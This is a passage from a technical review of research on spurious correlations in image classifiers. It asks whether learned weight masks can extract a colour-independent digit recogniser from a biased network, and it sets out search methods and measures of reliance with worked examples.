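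Coloured digits with around 1% conflicting examples seem favourable for learning the invariant feature. Kirichenko and colleagues report near-optimal results from refitting on their own coloured digits, even where the original network scored 0% on the worst group. The accuracies that De Moura Matos and colleagues found on uncorrelated digits are consistent with this.

### Do the two features occupy separate subnetworks?

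Even if a network has learned the invariant feature, that feature may share all its weights with the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues studied this with tasks simple enough to inspect unit by unit. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. In one task, the label is the product of ten entries in the string, and the spurious feature is the product of four other entries, which matches the label 90% of the time. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on a constant supply of new examples.

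The hidden units divided into two groups. Some quickly put large weights on the four spurious inputs, and almost all of these units kept those weights. The others developed large weights on the ten invariant inputs later. The units divided the same way in a second family of tasks, in which learning some inputs helps with learning the next, and in a four-layer network. In the four-layer network, the units for the invariant feature drew mainly on units of the same kind in the layer below. This separation is close to what the functional lottery ticket hypothesis requires.

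Their analysis also suggests why conflicting examples matter so much. Suppose part of the network already predicts as well as the spurious feature allows, and that the feature agrees with the label in a share λ of the examples. Aligned examples then leave an error of 1 − λ, and conflicting ones an error of λ. Weighted by how common they are, each kind contributes λ(1 − λ) to the training signal for the invariant feature, or 2λ(1 − λ) together. With no correlation the signal would be ½, so the correlation multiplies it by

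4λ(1 − λ)

This is 0.36 with 10% conflicting examples, 0.04 with 1%, and zero with none. In the unlimited-data experiments, the network eventually learned the invariant feature perfectly even at 1%, but it often did worse with a fixed training set. The result of zero without conflicting examples is consistent with the failure on cars and trucks. The network may have avoided this failure on the 7s and 9s because it learned something about them before the spurious half came to dominate, though neither paper tests this.

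When the correlation was strong, the spurious units kept their weights long after the network had learned the invariant feature, so there were still spurious units for a mask to remove. Refitting the last layer on balanced data almost completely removed their influence. In the task with products, it reduced the average output weight of the spurious units from 0.97 to 0.01, and that of the invariant units from 1.53 to 0.57.

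The image experiments by Qiu and colleagues are weak evidence for separate subnetworks, because the units used for invariant and spurious features overlap at least as much as one would expect if training did nothing to keep the features apart. They refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 twice, once to predict the invariant feature and once to predict the spurious one, and counted the units with sizeable weights each time. On Waterbirds, they found 135 units for birds and 72 for backgrounds, with 6 in common. They take such small overlaps to suggest two distinct networks, but the layer has 2,048 units, and two sets of this size drawn at random would share 4.7 on average. The overlap was 5 for Dominoes, where chance gives 3.4, and 12 for CelebA, where chance gives 9.7.

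Removing the shared units reduced accuracy only slightly, which is somewhat better evidence. When the correlations are converted to accuracies, bird recognition fell from 91.7% to 89.0% and background recognition from 91.3% to 90.8%. But nobody checked whether the units used for birds also respond to backgrounds, which determines whether a mask can keep one feature and drop the other.

The controlled tasks resemble Dominoes more than coloured digits. No input belongs to both features, so a unit can specialise by using only one feature's inputs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not be so neatly divided, and that it would be hard to prove the two subnetworks stay disjoint.

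### A check to run before any search

The last-layer refit is cheap, and it makes a sensible first step for anyone planning to search for a module:

1. Freeze the biased network and record the outputs of its last hidden layer on balanced images, in which every digit appears equally often in every colour.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the digit from these outputs.
3. Measure its accuracy on other balanced images, which neither the refit nor the later search has used.
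4. Repeat the refit on a network of the same design with random, untrained weights, and train another copy of the network in full on balanced data.

The last step gives a floor and a ceiling. The floor is especially important for digits because logistic regression on the raw pixels of ordinary MNIST already classifies about 92% of them correctly. A refit that scores 92% on coloured digits may therefore depend little on what the network learned.

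If the refit scores near the ceiling and well above the floor, the network has learned the invariant feature and the search is worth running. Claim A can still fail, because a refit can set the weights to any values, while a mask can only keep the existing weights or set them to zero. In the linear model with two mixed inputs, for example, no mask could remove the spurious feature, but a refit can give both inputs equal weight so that the spurious parts cancel exactly. If the search fails after a successful refit, then probably either the features are entangled in this way or the search was poor.

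If the refit scores no better than the floor, the last hidden layer has no usable information about the digit beyond what random weights would pass on. Two further checks are worthwhile before giving up on the network: refitting from earlier layers, which may hold information that later ones discard, and using more balanced images in case the regression had too few. If both fail, an unsuccessful search would be evidence only against this particular network, and the remedy would be more conflicting examples or an easier invariant feature. The failed search in *Agree to Disagree*, on two-part images with a perfect correlation, may be a case of this kind. A successful search would be more suspicious, since masking might have created the digit recogniser.

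## Searching for the module with a learned mask over frozen weights

When the refit succeeds, the network has learned to recognise the digits, and we can ask whether deleting weights would isolate that ability. Gradient descent can't search the possible masks directly, because it makes small changes and each entry in a mask must be either zero or one. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, avoided this problem by learning the probability of keeping each weight. Zhang and colleagues then used the technique to look for a digit module.

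### From scores to a mask

The search goes as follows:

1. Freeze the trained weights.
2. Give each weight a trainable score l. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)), so a score of 0 means an even chance.
3. Draw a random mask from these probabilities and run a batch of search data through the masked network.
4. Compute the loss on the target function, add a penalty for keeping weights, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.
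5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a new random mask each time, usually for thousands of batches.
6. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half and delete the rest.

Csordás and colleagues start every weight with a 90% chance of staying. Park and colleagues start every weight with a score of 1.5, which gives it about an 82% chance. In their coloured-digit network of 1.3 million weights, the first random mask therefore deletes about 237,000. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages from the training data. Those averages need freezing too, because if the search re-estimates them on new images, the result is no longer the trained network with some weights deleted.

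The random draw in step 3 uses the Gumbel-sigmoid formula:

s = σ( (l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ )

U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is a positive constant called the temperature. The term with the logarithms is noise centred on zero. If the score exceeds the noise, s is above one half and the mask keeps the weight for this batch (b = 1). Otherwise, the mask removes it (b = 0). Csordás and colleagues prove that b equals 1 with probability exactly σ(l).

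They round s to zero or one because a fractional mask could rescale the weights and so change the function that the network computes. But rounding also removes the gradient, since a tiny change in the score almost never changes b. The straight-through estimator is a workaround. It uses the rounded value b to compute the network's output, and treats b as if it were s when computing the gradient. If w is the frozen weight and w′ = bw is its masked value, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the score is then

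(∂L/∂w′) · w · s(1 − s)/τ

plus the gradient of the penalty.

For example, a weight of 0.8 might have a score of 1.5 at temperature 1. With U₁ = 0.3 and U₂ = 0.6, the noise is 0.857, so s = σ(1.5 − 0.857) = σ(0.643) = 0.655 and the weight stays. If the weight carries colour information, the search images have random colours, and the loss on this batch rises by 0.5 per unit increase in w′, then the gradient with respect to the score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.655 × 0.345 = 0.090. A penalty with a slope of 0.001 (far larger than usual, to make its effect visible) raises this to 0.091. With a learning rate of 1, the score falls to 1.409, which lowers the probability of keeping the weight from 81.8% to 80.4%.

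On the next batch, U₁ = 0.1 and U₂ = 0.8 give noise of 2.334, so s is 0.284 and the weight drops out. Its score still changes, because the estimator uses s. If the weight would have helped on this batch's images, with a slope of −0.3, the gradient after the penalty is −0.048. The score then rises to 1.456 and the probability of keeping the weight rises to 81.1%. Over thousands of batches, this probability drifts towards 0 for weights that mostly hurt and towards 1 for weights that mostly help.

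The estimate is crude because the slope at one point may poorly predict the effect of removing a weight of 0.8 entirely. Csordás and colleagues note that the errors don't build up from layer to layer, since each gradient path passes through only one rounding. They also found that final probabilities gather near 0 and 1, so the cut at one half is fairly harmless. The one exception was a language network with many interchangeable input weights, where each weight ended with a low probability of being kept, so the cut removed the whole input layer. They fixed this by making the layer smaller.

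### Temperature, penalty and the unit to mask

Csordás and colleagues set the temperature τ to 1 in all their experiments. They argue that it can be chosen freely, because the probability of keeping a weight doesn't depend on τ, and their optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients and so should cancel the factor 1/τ. This argument is not quite right, because s also depends on τ. In the first batch above, the score exceeded the noise by 0.643 and the factor s(1 − s)/τ was 0.226, while for a near-tie with a difference of 0.05 it would be 0.250. At a temperature of 0.1, these become 0.016 and 2.35, so nearly all the learning would come from near-ties. A temperature of 1 avoids this, and there seems to be little reason to go much lower.

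The penalty matters more. Some weights hurt performance on the search data, and the task loss alone is enough to remove them. Others make no difference, and only the penalty gives the search a reason to delete those. Csordás and colleagues add α Σ lᵢ to the loss, which lowers every score at a steady rate unless the task loss resists. Park and colleagues restate the objective of Zhang and colleagues in a slightly different form:

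minimise over l:  E[ ℓ(f(x; m⊙θ), y) ] + λ Σᵢ |lᵢ|

ℓ is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), and the average is over search examples and random masks. The absolute value pulls both positive and negative scores toward zero, so a weight that makes no difference should end up near zero, right at the threshold. This may not matter much in practice, since Park and colleagues used the same penalty with their own loss and deleted over 90% of the weights in ResNet-18, a standard image network.

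For coloured digits, they follow Zhang and colleagues in setting λ to 10⁻⁸. The 1.3 million scores each start at 1.5, so the total penalty starts at about 0.02, compared with a loss of 2.3 for guessing among ten classes. For other networks, they suggest starting with a λ of roughly 0.1 divided by the number of weights.

If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps weights that the function doesn't need, which can make two modules seem to overlap more than they do. Too strong a penalty deletes needed weights. Csordás and colleagues tune the penalty strength, α, by learning a mask on the full original task. They raise α until accuracy starts to drop, then lower it until the masked network has, for example, more than 95% of the dense network's accuracy.

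This check can miss a failure when the original task is biased. With 1% conflicting examples, a mask that kept only the colour weights would score about 99% on the training data and pass, even if the penalty had removed everything related to shape. It is safer to learn masks at several penalty strengths and compare them on held-out balanced images.

A mask can act on single weights or on whole neurons. Csordás and colleagues favour weights because the weights do the computing, while units mainly carry signals and can be shared by several functions. If a unit receives shape information through some weights and colour through others, a mask over weights can remove the colour and keep the shape, whereas a mask over units must keep or remove both.

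The argument for larger units is that they give the search less freedom. The coloured-digit network has three convolutional layers with 64, 128 and 256 filters, so a mask over filters involves 448 yes-or-no choices, while a mask over weights involves 1.3 million. There are 2⁴⁴⁸ masks over filters, which is fewer than 10¹³⁵, so they can't produce every possible labelling of more than 135 images with ten classes. A mask over weights has no such limit at any realistic number of search images, so in principle it could memorise their labels. Park and colleagues argue that drawing a new random mask for every batch prevents this, because no fixed set of weights is available to store individual examples. That is plausible, and easy to check by testing the module on images the search has not used.

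### Do different functions use different weights?

A digit module can exist only if the weights for shape are at least partly separate from the weights for colour. Csordás and colleagues tested for this kind of separation with functions they could define exactly. In one task, a network received two two-digit numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, much as shape and colour reach a classifier through the same pixels. The researchers trained two networks to near-perfect accuracy, a feedforward network with five layers of 2,000 units and an LSTM, which processes its input over several time steps. They then froze each network's weights and learned one mask on additions and another on multiplications.

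Their second task tested whether a network reuses a module when it needs the same function twice. The network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair, and they learned a mask for each sum.

They also inverted each mask, deleting only the weights it had kept. If this ruins one function and leaves the other intact, the two functions use separate weights. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and guessing would score about 1%.

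| Network | Mask learned on | Mask: same function | Mask: other function | Inverted: same function | Inverted: other function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 100 | 0 | 13 | 69 |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 100 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| LSTM | Addition | 100 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Feedforward | a + b | 100 | 1 | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | c + d | 100 | 1 | 21 | 92 |
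| LSTM | a + b | 100 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | c + d | 100 | 1 | 2 | 99 |

Each mask preserved its own operation perfectly and lost the other. With the addition mask, the feedforward network tended to add the numbers even when instructed to multiply. The LSTM more often produced neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that it had mixed the two operations more thoroughly.

The inverted masks show that addition and multiplication nevertheless shared weights, mostly in the first and last layers. Deleting the addition weights from the feedforward network reduced multiplication accuracy to 69%. In the LSTM, deleting the weights for either operation destroyed both. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so deleting its module removes a larger part of the network.

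This kind of overlap doesn't rule out claim A. A digit module may share weights with colour recognition, as long as the weights it keeps can't recognise colour on their own. The arithmetic results are encouraging on that point, but the comparison with digits is imperfect. The arithmetic networks learned two different tasks and received an explicit instruction for which one to do. A digit network can use either shape or colour to reach the same answer, and nothing in the input indicates which to use.

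Deleting the weights for a + b barely affected c + d, so each network had learned addition separately for each pair. To check that the search could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues edited a trained feedforward network so that both pairs reached the hidden layers in the same form. The two masks then agreed almost completely in those layers.

Csordás and colleagues also found little sharing when they trained one network on a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. In principle, the first layer could undo the scrambling so that the later layers could do the same work for every task. Instead, the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights until the network ran out of free ones. They suggest that ordinary networks have difficulty sending data from different places to a common module because the weights that move the data also transform it.

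If networks treat colours in the same way, they may recognise a green 3 and a blue 3 with partly different weights. The digit module would then be a set of colour-specific detectors, and those for rare combinations would have been trained on very few examples. We can't tell from the arithmetic experiments whether this happens.

A search may also find only one of several possible modules. When Csordás and colleagues inverted the masks for the two sums only in the hidden layers, leaving the input and output layers whole, the networks still scored around 90% on both sums. The hidden layers evidently contained spare subnetworks that could compute the same sums. Still, the search itself was quite repeatable. The researchers trained ten small image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and searched twice for the module that handles a given pair of classes. On average,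 93% of the weights that appeared in either mask appeared in both.

Another of their CIFAR-10 experiments is more relevant to spurious features. They learned a mask on nine of the ten classes but kept the output connections of the missing class, so that any loss of accuracy would come from the layers that detect features. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in the much deeper ResNet-110, while the other classes lost little. With the airplane-specific weights removed, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which Csordás and colleagues attribute to the blue background the three classes share. If they are right, the mask separated some of the weights that detect airplanes from those that detect blue backgrounds. But they inferred the role of the background from the pattern of mistakes and did not test it by changing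 the backgrounds.

*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes the evidence on whether networks are modular as mixed. It cites both these experiments and later work in which language and vision models often did split tasks into modular subnetworks.

### Search data

The search data probably matter more than any of the settings above, because the search keeps only the weights those data require. Csordás and colleagues showed this with SCAN, a dataset of short commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into a sequence of moves. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on the full range of commands, so the frozen weights could translate all of them. Then they learned masks on restricted sets of commands, including one in which a command like "jump" appeared only on its own.

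The masked networks did much worse on combinations absent from the search data, which the dense networks could handle. In the LSTM, the search had deleted almost half of the output-layer weights for the jumping move. Masks learned on easy school mathematics problems also lost accuracy on harder problems that follow the same rules. Csordás and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the networks had learned patterns specific to certain combinations, since a network that applied general rules would need the same weights for both sets of examples.

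Coloured digits raise the same difficulty. If the search uses the biased training images, of which 1% are conflicting examples, the weights needed only for blue 3s and other rare combinations have little effect on the loss, so the search can delete them. The weights that carry colour help on the other 99% of the images, so the search tends to keep them.

When the search uses randomly coloured images instead, colour indicates the wrong class nine times out of ten, so weights that carry it to the output raise the loss. Every combination of digit and colour is equally common, so the search has to keep whatever weights the network uses to recognise each one. The best mask in the linear model with sixteen weights changed for the same reason.

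Park and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues' method therefore needs enough known conflicting examples. When they ran it on digits with 1% conflicting examples and no other help, it scored 80.4% on unbiased test images after retraining, slightly below an ordinary network's 81.7%.

### The oracle search for a digit module

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a good subnetwork exists inside a biased network, so they searched for one using data with the same distribution as the test data. This makes it an oracle search, because it uses information about the test conditions that would not normally be available. They first trained networks on FullColoredMNIST, their ten-class set of coloured digits, by four methods: ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation, risk extrapolation and group distributionally robust optimisation. They then learned masks over the trained networks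 with the Gumbel-sigmoid formula, using digit recognition as the target function.

Zhang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that in biased models "there still exist unbiased functional subnetworks". They add in their slides that the result partly reflects how effectively a suitable structure can extract the invariant feature.

They connect this to the idea that methods such as invariant risk minimisation mainly select among features that a network has already learned. As support, they cite work on risk extrapolation, which observed that the penalties in these methods work well only when introduced after about a hundred training steps. This delay would give the network time to learn both shape and colour before the penalty starts to favour one. The masks can test this idea by comparing modules from an ordinary network and from one trained with such a penalty. If the modules perform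 about equally well, the two networks have probably learned similar features and differ in how much their outputs depend on each. If the module from the ordinary network is much worse, the penalty has probably changed what the network learned.

Using an oracle to test claim A is legitimate because the claim is that a good mask exists for the trained weights, and a mask that works proves this however someone found it. The images used to measure final accuracy must still differ from the search images, even though both come from the same distribution, because a mask with over a million entries can fit its search images by chance. If the two sets are separate, a module that beats the dense network on randomly coloured digits establishes the weak reading of the claim.

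Better accuracy alone does not justify the strong reading, or the word "unbiased" in the abstract. Balanced data push the search away from colour, which makes the result more informative than a comparison of accuracies between arbitrary masks. But if shape and colour share weights, the best available mask may still rely partly on colour.

The search may also create some or all of the module it finds. Learning a mask is a form of training, here on labelled images without the spurious correlation, and masks can produce working classifiers even from random weights. This is less of a concern for the arithmetic networks of Csordás and colleagues, who learned each mask on part of the network's original training data. An oracle search uses new data, which adds information about which features to trust.

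For claim C the experiment provides no support, because it doesn't use biased data for the search.

A failed oracle search is more informative than a failed search on biased data, because correlation in the search data can't explain the failure. De Moura Matos and colleagues report such a failure for digits with only 0.1% conflicting examples. In a training set the size of MNIST, that would be about 60 images, fewer than the 90 mismatched pairs of digit and colour. The dense network scored 10% on unbiased test images, the same as guessing, and the subnetwork they extracted using the biased training data scored 15.7%. FFW, a rival method that uses an unbiased training set, also failed to find a subnetwork that performed well. They take this to suggest that no such subnetwork exists when the correlation is this strong.

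That reading is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the network never learned the shapes or learned them in a form that no mask can separate from the background colour. We can't tell which from the dense network's score of 10%, but refitting the last layer on balanced digits would help. Only the second case would count against claim A for networks that have learned the invariant feature.

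## Measuring how far the module relies on spurious inputs

A module that recognises randomly coloured digits better than the dense network may still use colour, as the linear model with three spurious weights showed. Researchers can measure reliance on spurious inputs in several ways, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same module.

### One test set and three networks

To compare the measures, suppose we have 100 drawings, ten of each digit, and copy each one in each of the ten training colours. Of these 1,000 test images, 100 are aligned and 900 are conflicting, and colour carries no information about the digit.

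The results in the table are invented too. The dense network misreads two of the ten images for each of the 90 mismatched pairs of digit and colour, and its wrong answer is always the class that had that colour in training. The module makes the same kind of mistake only four times, each with a different digit and a different colour. The last column describes a module that ignores colour but misreads one badly drawn 4 as a 9, whatever its colour.

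| Measure | Dense network | Module | Colour-blind module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, aligned images | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy, conflicting images | 80% | 99.6% | 99% |
| Accuracy, worst pair of digit and colour | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Predictions changed by repainting | 20% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Average shift in probability after repainting | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Mutual information, prediction and colour | 0.18 bits | 0.0005 bits | 0 bits |
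| Mutual information, label and colour | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The module is slightly more accurate than the one that ignores colour, but changing a digit's colour shifts the first module's predicted probabilities almost as much as it shifts the dense network's.

### Accuracy by group

The simplest measure is the difference in accuracy between aligned and conflicting examples, which is 20 points for the dense network. It requires no repainting, so it also works on photographs. But it misses any reliance too weak to change an answer, which is why the module passes this test.

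A small gap can also mean that a network does badly everywhere. De Moura Matos and colleagues tested several methods on digits with two background colours, one on the left and one on the right, each correlated with the class in training. FFW, the method that uses an unbiased training set, had small gaps but low accuracy, scoring between 35% and 40% on all four combinations of aligned and conflicting colours.

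The same experiment shows why it matters which spurious feature defines the groups. The ordinary network scored 30.3% when only the left colour conflicted and 97.2% when only the right one did. The subnetwork extracted from it scored 44.5% and 88.8%. Averaged over the right colour, the gap between left-aligned and left-conflicting images shrank from 81 points to 68. Averaged over the left colour, the gap for the right colour grew from 14 points to 24. The mask seems to have reduced reliance on the left colour and increased it on the right, so measuring only the left colour would have shown an improvement.

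Worst-group accuracy can reveal failures that an average hides. If the dense network's 180 mistakes covered every image in 18 digit-colour pairs, its accuracy on conflicting images would still be 80%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. However, the measure is noisy. With ten images per pair, one mistake lowers a pair's accuracy by ten points. If every prediction had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, at least one of the 100 pairs would almost certainly score 90% or less. The 90% in the table therefore can't distinguish the module from the colour-blind one.

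### The swap test

In a swap test, the experimenter holds the digit fixed, changes the colour, and compares the outputs. In the example, the experimenter changes each of the 100 drawings from its usual colour to each of the other nine, which makes 900 swaps. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of language models that simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation, defines two measures for such comparisons. The flip rate is the share of examples whose predicted label changes. The probability delta is the average absolute change in the probability of the originally predicted class.

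The module's flip rate is 4 in 900, or 0.4%, but its average probability for the right digit falls by 0.35, from 0.97 in the usual colour to 0.62 in the others. The module still picks the right digit nearly every time because the next most likely digit averages only 0.33. Fainter or untidier digits would probably produce many more flips.

We should expect some predictions to flip even when a network hasn't learned a shortcut. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports adding a small marker to the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the automobile class. The marker changed 33.5% of predictions in a network that had learned to use it and 1.2% in a matched clean network. The flip rate of a matched clean network is a more realistic baseline than zero.

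It also matters which classes gain probability. Green paint could lower the probability of a 7 because the network associates green with 3, or because green digits are harder to read. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) defines a score that helps separate these causes. It is computed by adding the spurious signal to an input that lacks it, and that the model doesn't already assign to the associated class, then recording the probability of that class. If painting a 7 green raises the probability of 3 from nearly zero to 0.33, the module is using the learned correlation. If the lost probability spreads evenly over all the classes, poor legibility is more likely.

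Reliance on colour can go unnoticed in two ways. First, if the experimenter repaints a green 7 in another wrong colour, the probability of 7 may stay at 0.62 while the 0.33 moves from 3 to some other class. Comparing all ten probabilities avoids this. Second, probabilities barely move when a network is very confident. Suppose the raw score for the right digit exceeds the score for the colour's class by 12 before the swap and by 6 after it. If those are the only two classes, the probability of the right digit falls by just 0.0025, even though its lead has halved. Reporting the change in the difference between raw scores as well would reveal this effect.

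The main limitation of the swap test is that it needs data in which the spurious feature can change on its own, which rules out CelebA.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the prediction Ŷ and the colour B it is

I(Ŷ; B) = Σ p(ŷ, b) log₂ [ p(ŷ, b) / (p(ŷ) p(b)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of predicted class and colour. It is zero when the two are independent. With ten equally common colours, it reaches its maximum of 3.32 bits when the colour can be worked out from the prediction. De Moura Matos and colleagues call a network biased towards a feature B if I(Ŷ; B) differs from I(Y; B) on unbiased test data, where Y is the true label. In practice, the first is usually much larger.

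Of the 100 green test images in the example, the dense network labels 28 as 3s (all ten green 3s plus two of each other digit) and eight as each of the other classes. The pattern is the same for every colour, so

I(Ŷ; B) = 0.28 log₂ 2.8 + 0.72 log₂ 0.8 = 0.18 bits

compared with zero for the label. The module's four mistakes give 0.0005 bits.

The comparison with the label matters because an accurate network's output will correlate with colour whenever the label does. On training images with 1% conflicting examples, a classifier that used only shape would still have 3.21 bits of mutual information with colour, exactly as much as the label. Even on unbiased data, estimates from a finite sample come out too high. If the experimenter coloured 1,000 images at random, the estimate would average about 0.06 bits for the colour-blind module and a similar amount for the label.

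I(Y; B) describes the dataset, not the network. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) points out that this measure doesn't account for how hard each feature is to learn. If noise covers the birds in a set of photographs, a network will rely more on the backgrounds, but the mutual information between background and label stays the same.

I(Ŷ; B) can also miss reliance whose effects cancel out. A network that classified green 3s as 7s and green 7s as 3s would make each prediction equally often in every colour, so the measure would be zero. Computing the mutual information separately for each true digit and averaging would reveal the dependence. For the module, this raises the figure from 0.0005 to 0.014 bits. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) recommends conditioning on the label for a different reason, because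 in biased data the spurious feature and the network's internal features are correlated through the label even if the network ignores the spurious feature.

Neither version uses the module's probabilities, so both miss most of its reliance. We can fix this by drawing each prediction at random from the ten output probabilities instead of taking the most probable class. The average probability of class 3 across the 100 green images is then 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.394, and the mutual information rises to about 0.43 bits. The mutual information for the colour-blind module is still zero.

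### Information that is present but unused

Another common approach is to train a small classifier, called a decoder or probe, to predict the colour from the module's internal activations. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) describes fitting a logistic regression to a network's representations to estimate how much information they contain about the spurious feature.

If the decoder succeeds, colour information has reached that layer, but the output may not depend on it. Suppose the last hidden layer has one unit that responds to shape and another to colour, and the mask has removed every outgoing weight from the colour unit. The decoder can then recover the colour perfectly from the colour unit, but repainting a digit doesn't change the module's output. The last-layer refit described earlier relies on the same distinction.

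A decoder's failure to recover colour can be more informative than its success. The output depends on the image only through the last hidden layer, so the prediction can't contain more information about colour than that layer does. De Moura Matos and colleagues use this limit in their search by penalising the mask for the colour information that a decoder can extract. A failure is informative only if the decoder is good enough, since a linear decoder can fail where a more flexible one would succeed. Decoding can help to rule out reliance on colour, but establishing reliance requires changing the colour and observing the output.

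### Keeping a subnetwork, then removing it

The measures so far apply to the module alone and don't show where in the dense network the two functions are located. Csordás and colleagues investigated this for arithmetic by inverting their masks. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) applied the same idea to tasks that combine two simpler functions.

In one task, a network saw four images, each containing two shapes, and had to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it. The fourth broke at least one of these two conditions. The test then went as follows:

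1. Train the network on the combined task and freeze its weights.
2. Learn a mask on a task that depends only on whether one shape is inside the other.
3. Test the resulting subnetwork on two sets of examples. In the first, the odd image breaks only the inside condition. In the second, it breaks only the contact condition.
4. Invert the mask, which removes the subnetwork from the full network, and test what remains on the same two sets.

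If the network computes the two functions separately, the subnetwork should do better on the first set and the remaining network on the second. If it has learned only the combination, neither should do better on one set than on the other.

Lepori and colleagues used two convolutional image networks, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, and a small language model, BERT-Small. They also tried vision transformers, but none learned the tasks well enough to include. Each image task combined two of three functions: inside, contact and the number of shapes. The language tasks depended on whether two words in a sentence, such as a subject and its verb, were singular or plural.

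This gave 16 combinations of network, task and target function, and the subnetworks did significantly better on their own function in all of them. After the subnetwork was removed, the remaining network's accuracy on the two functions differed significantly in only eight. When the task combined contact with number, ResNet-50 seemed to handle contact in a separable part of the network, but number was more spread out. One of the contact subnetworks kept 8.2 million of the 19.4 million weights in the masked layers, so a separable subnetwork is not always small. Starting from pretrained weights made the separation more consistent in the language model but not in the image networks.

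The eight successful removals are better evidence of separation than the 16 successful subnetworks, because learning a mask can itself produce a working classifier. But the removal results are also somewhat biased towards the hypothesis, because Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 search settings for each network and function and kept the one with the largest difference after removal on validation data. They measured the results on separate test data, which prevents simple overfitting, but the results still describe the most separable division they could find.

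The networks in the original test needed both functions to solve their task, but a coloured-digit classifier can manage with either shape or colour. The adapted test therefore has to use images on which the two give different answers, such as a blue 3, where shape points to 3 and colour to 7. The experimenter can run the module and the remaining network on the 900 conflicting images and count how often each answers with the digit, with the colour's class, or with neither.

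The possible results for the remaining network have different implications:

- If it mostly answers with the colour's class, it can still recognise colour without the module's weights.
- If it answers at random, the two functions may share weights, or the removal may have damaged the network in general. Csordás and colleagues warn that inverting a mask is informative only about entirely separate weights.
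- If it mostly answers with the digit, it contains a second digit recogniser, so the module is sufficient for reading digits but not necessary.

None of these results establishes that the module ignores colour. Suppose the remaining network in the invented example predicts the colour's class on 700 of the 900 images and the digit's class on only 50. The removal test would clearly succeed, but the module's probabilities would still shift by 0.35 after repainting. The dense network would have colour weights both inside and outside the module.

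### What the word "only" requires

The claim that a module relies only on invariant features requires evidence that its output barely changes across the whole range of the spurious feature, including values absent from training. Tests with the training colours show only whether the module uses the learned correlation.

Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions*, found that an ordinary network classified digits much less accurately when their colours were new to it. They gave each digit its own colour in 80% of the training images and used the other digits' colours in the remaining 20%. The network scored 97.6% on test digits in familiar but wrong colours and 85.1% on digits in colours it had never seen. The first score alone would suggest that the network hardly relied on colour.

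New colours needn't cause such a loss. In a harder version, where the remaining 20% had colours unrelated to any digit, ordinary training reached 38.7% accuracy on familiar wrong colours and 53.3% on new ones. Penalising differences between the network's average predictions for the two groups of training images raised these accuracies to 98.5% and 98.6%, though they could still hide shifts in probability like the module's.

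In their slides, Zhang and colleagues describe their learned structure as "invariant to any kinds of spurious color relationship". This claim is about how colours relate to digits, so a module could pass a test of it and still respond to an unfamiliar colour.

A stricter test would recolour each drawing across a grid of hues and brightness levels, including grey, while keeping enough contrast for the digit to stay legible. The experimenter would record the largest shift in the output for each drawing, because an average could hide a strong response to one colour. The same measurement on a network trained on randomly coloured digits would provide a baseline. The number of drawings limits the precision more than the number of colours does. If the predicted label changes for none of 100 randomly chosen drawings, it could still change for up to 3% of all such drawings, at 95% confidence, however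 many colours the experimenter tries.

The test covers only reliance on colour. A module that passed it might still use stroke thickness or the digit's position, so a claim that it relies only on shape would need a similar test for each.

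## Checking that the search found a module and did not create one

A subnetwork that recognises digits in every colour, and gives almost the same output whatever the colour, might still be little evidence about the network it came from. Learning a mask uses labelled images, a loss and gradient descent, as ordinary training does, but a mask can only keep each weight or set it to zero. If that is enough freedom to build a digit recogniser from weights that never recognised digits, a successful search may have created the module rather than found it.

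### Masks over untrained weights

Training a mask over random weights is enough to classify plain digits. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze the 266,000 weights of a fully connected network at their random starting values and trained only a mask. As in the search for a digit module, they learned a probability of keeping each weight and drew random masks from these probabilities. The masked network classified 95.3% of MNIST test images correctly. With no mask, or with a random one, the network scored about 10%.

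They did the same with small convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and its last column is for a network with four convolutional layers.

| Weights and mask | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, mask derived from a trained copy | 79.3 | 23.7 |
| Random weights, learned mask | 95.3 | 65.4 |
| Random signs only, rescaled, learned mask | 98.0 | 72.5 |
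| Trained weights, no mask | 97.7 | 75.4 |

The mask in the first row keeps the weights that kept their sign during training and ended up large. For the third row, Zhou and colleagues kept each weight's random sign but gave all the weights in a layer the same size, and rescaled the layer to make up for the deleted weights. On digits, the resulting network did slightly better than one with trained weights.

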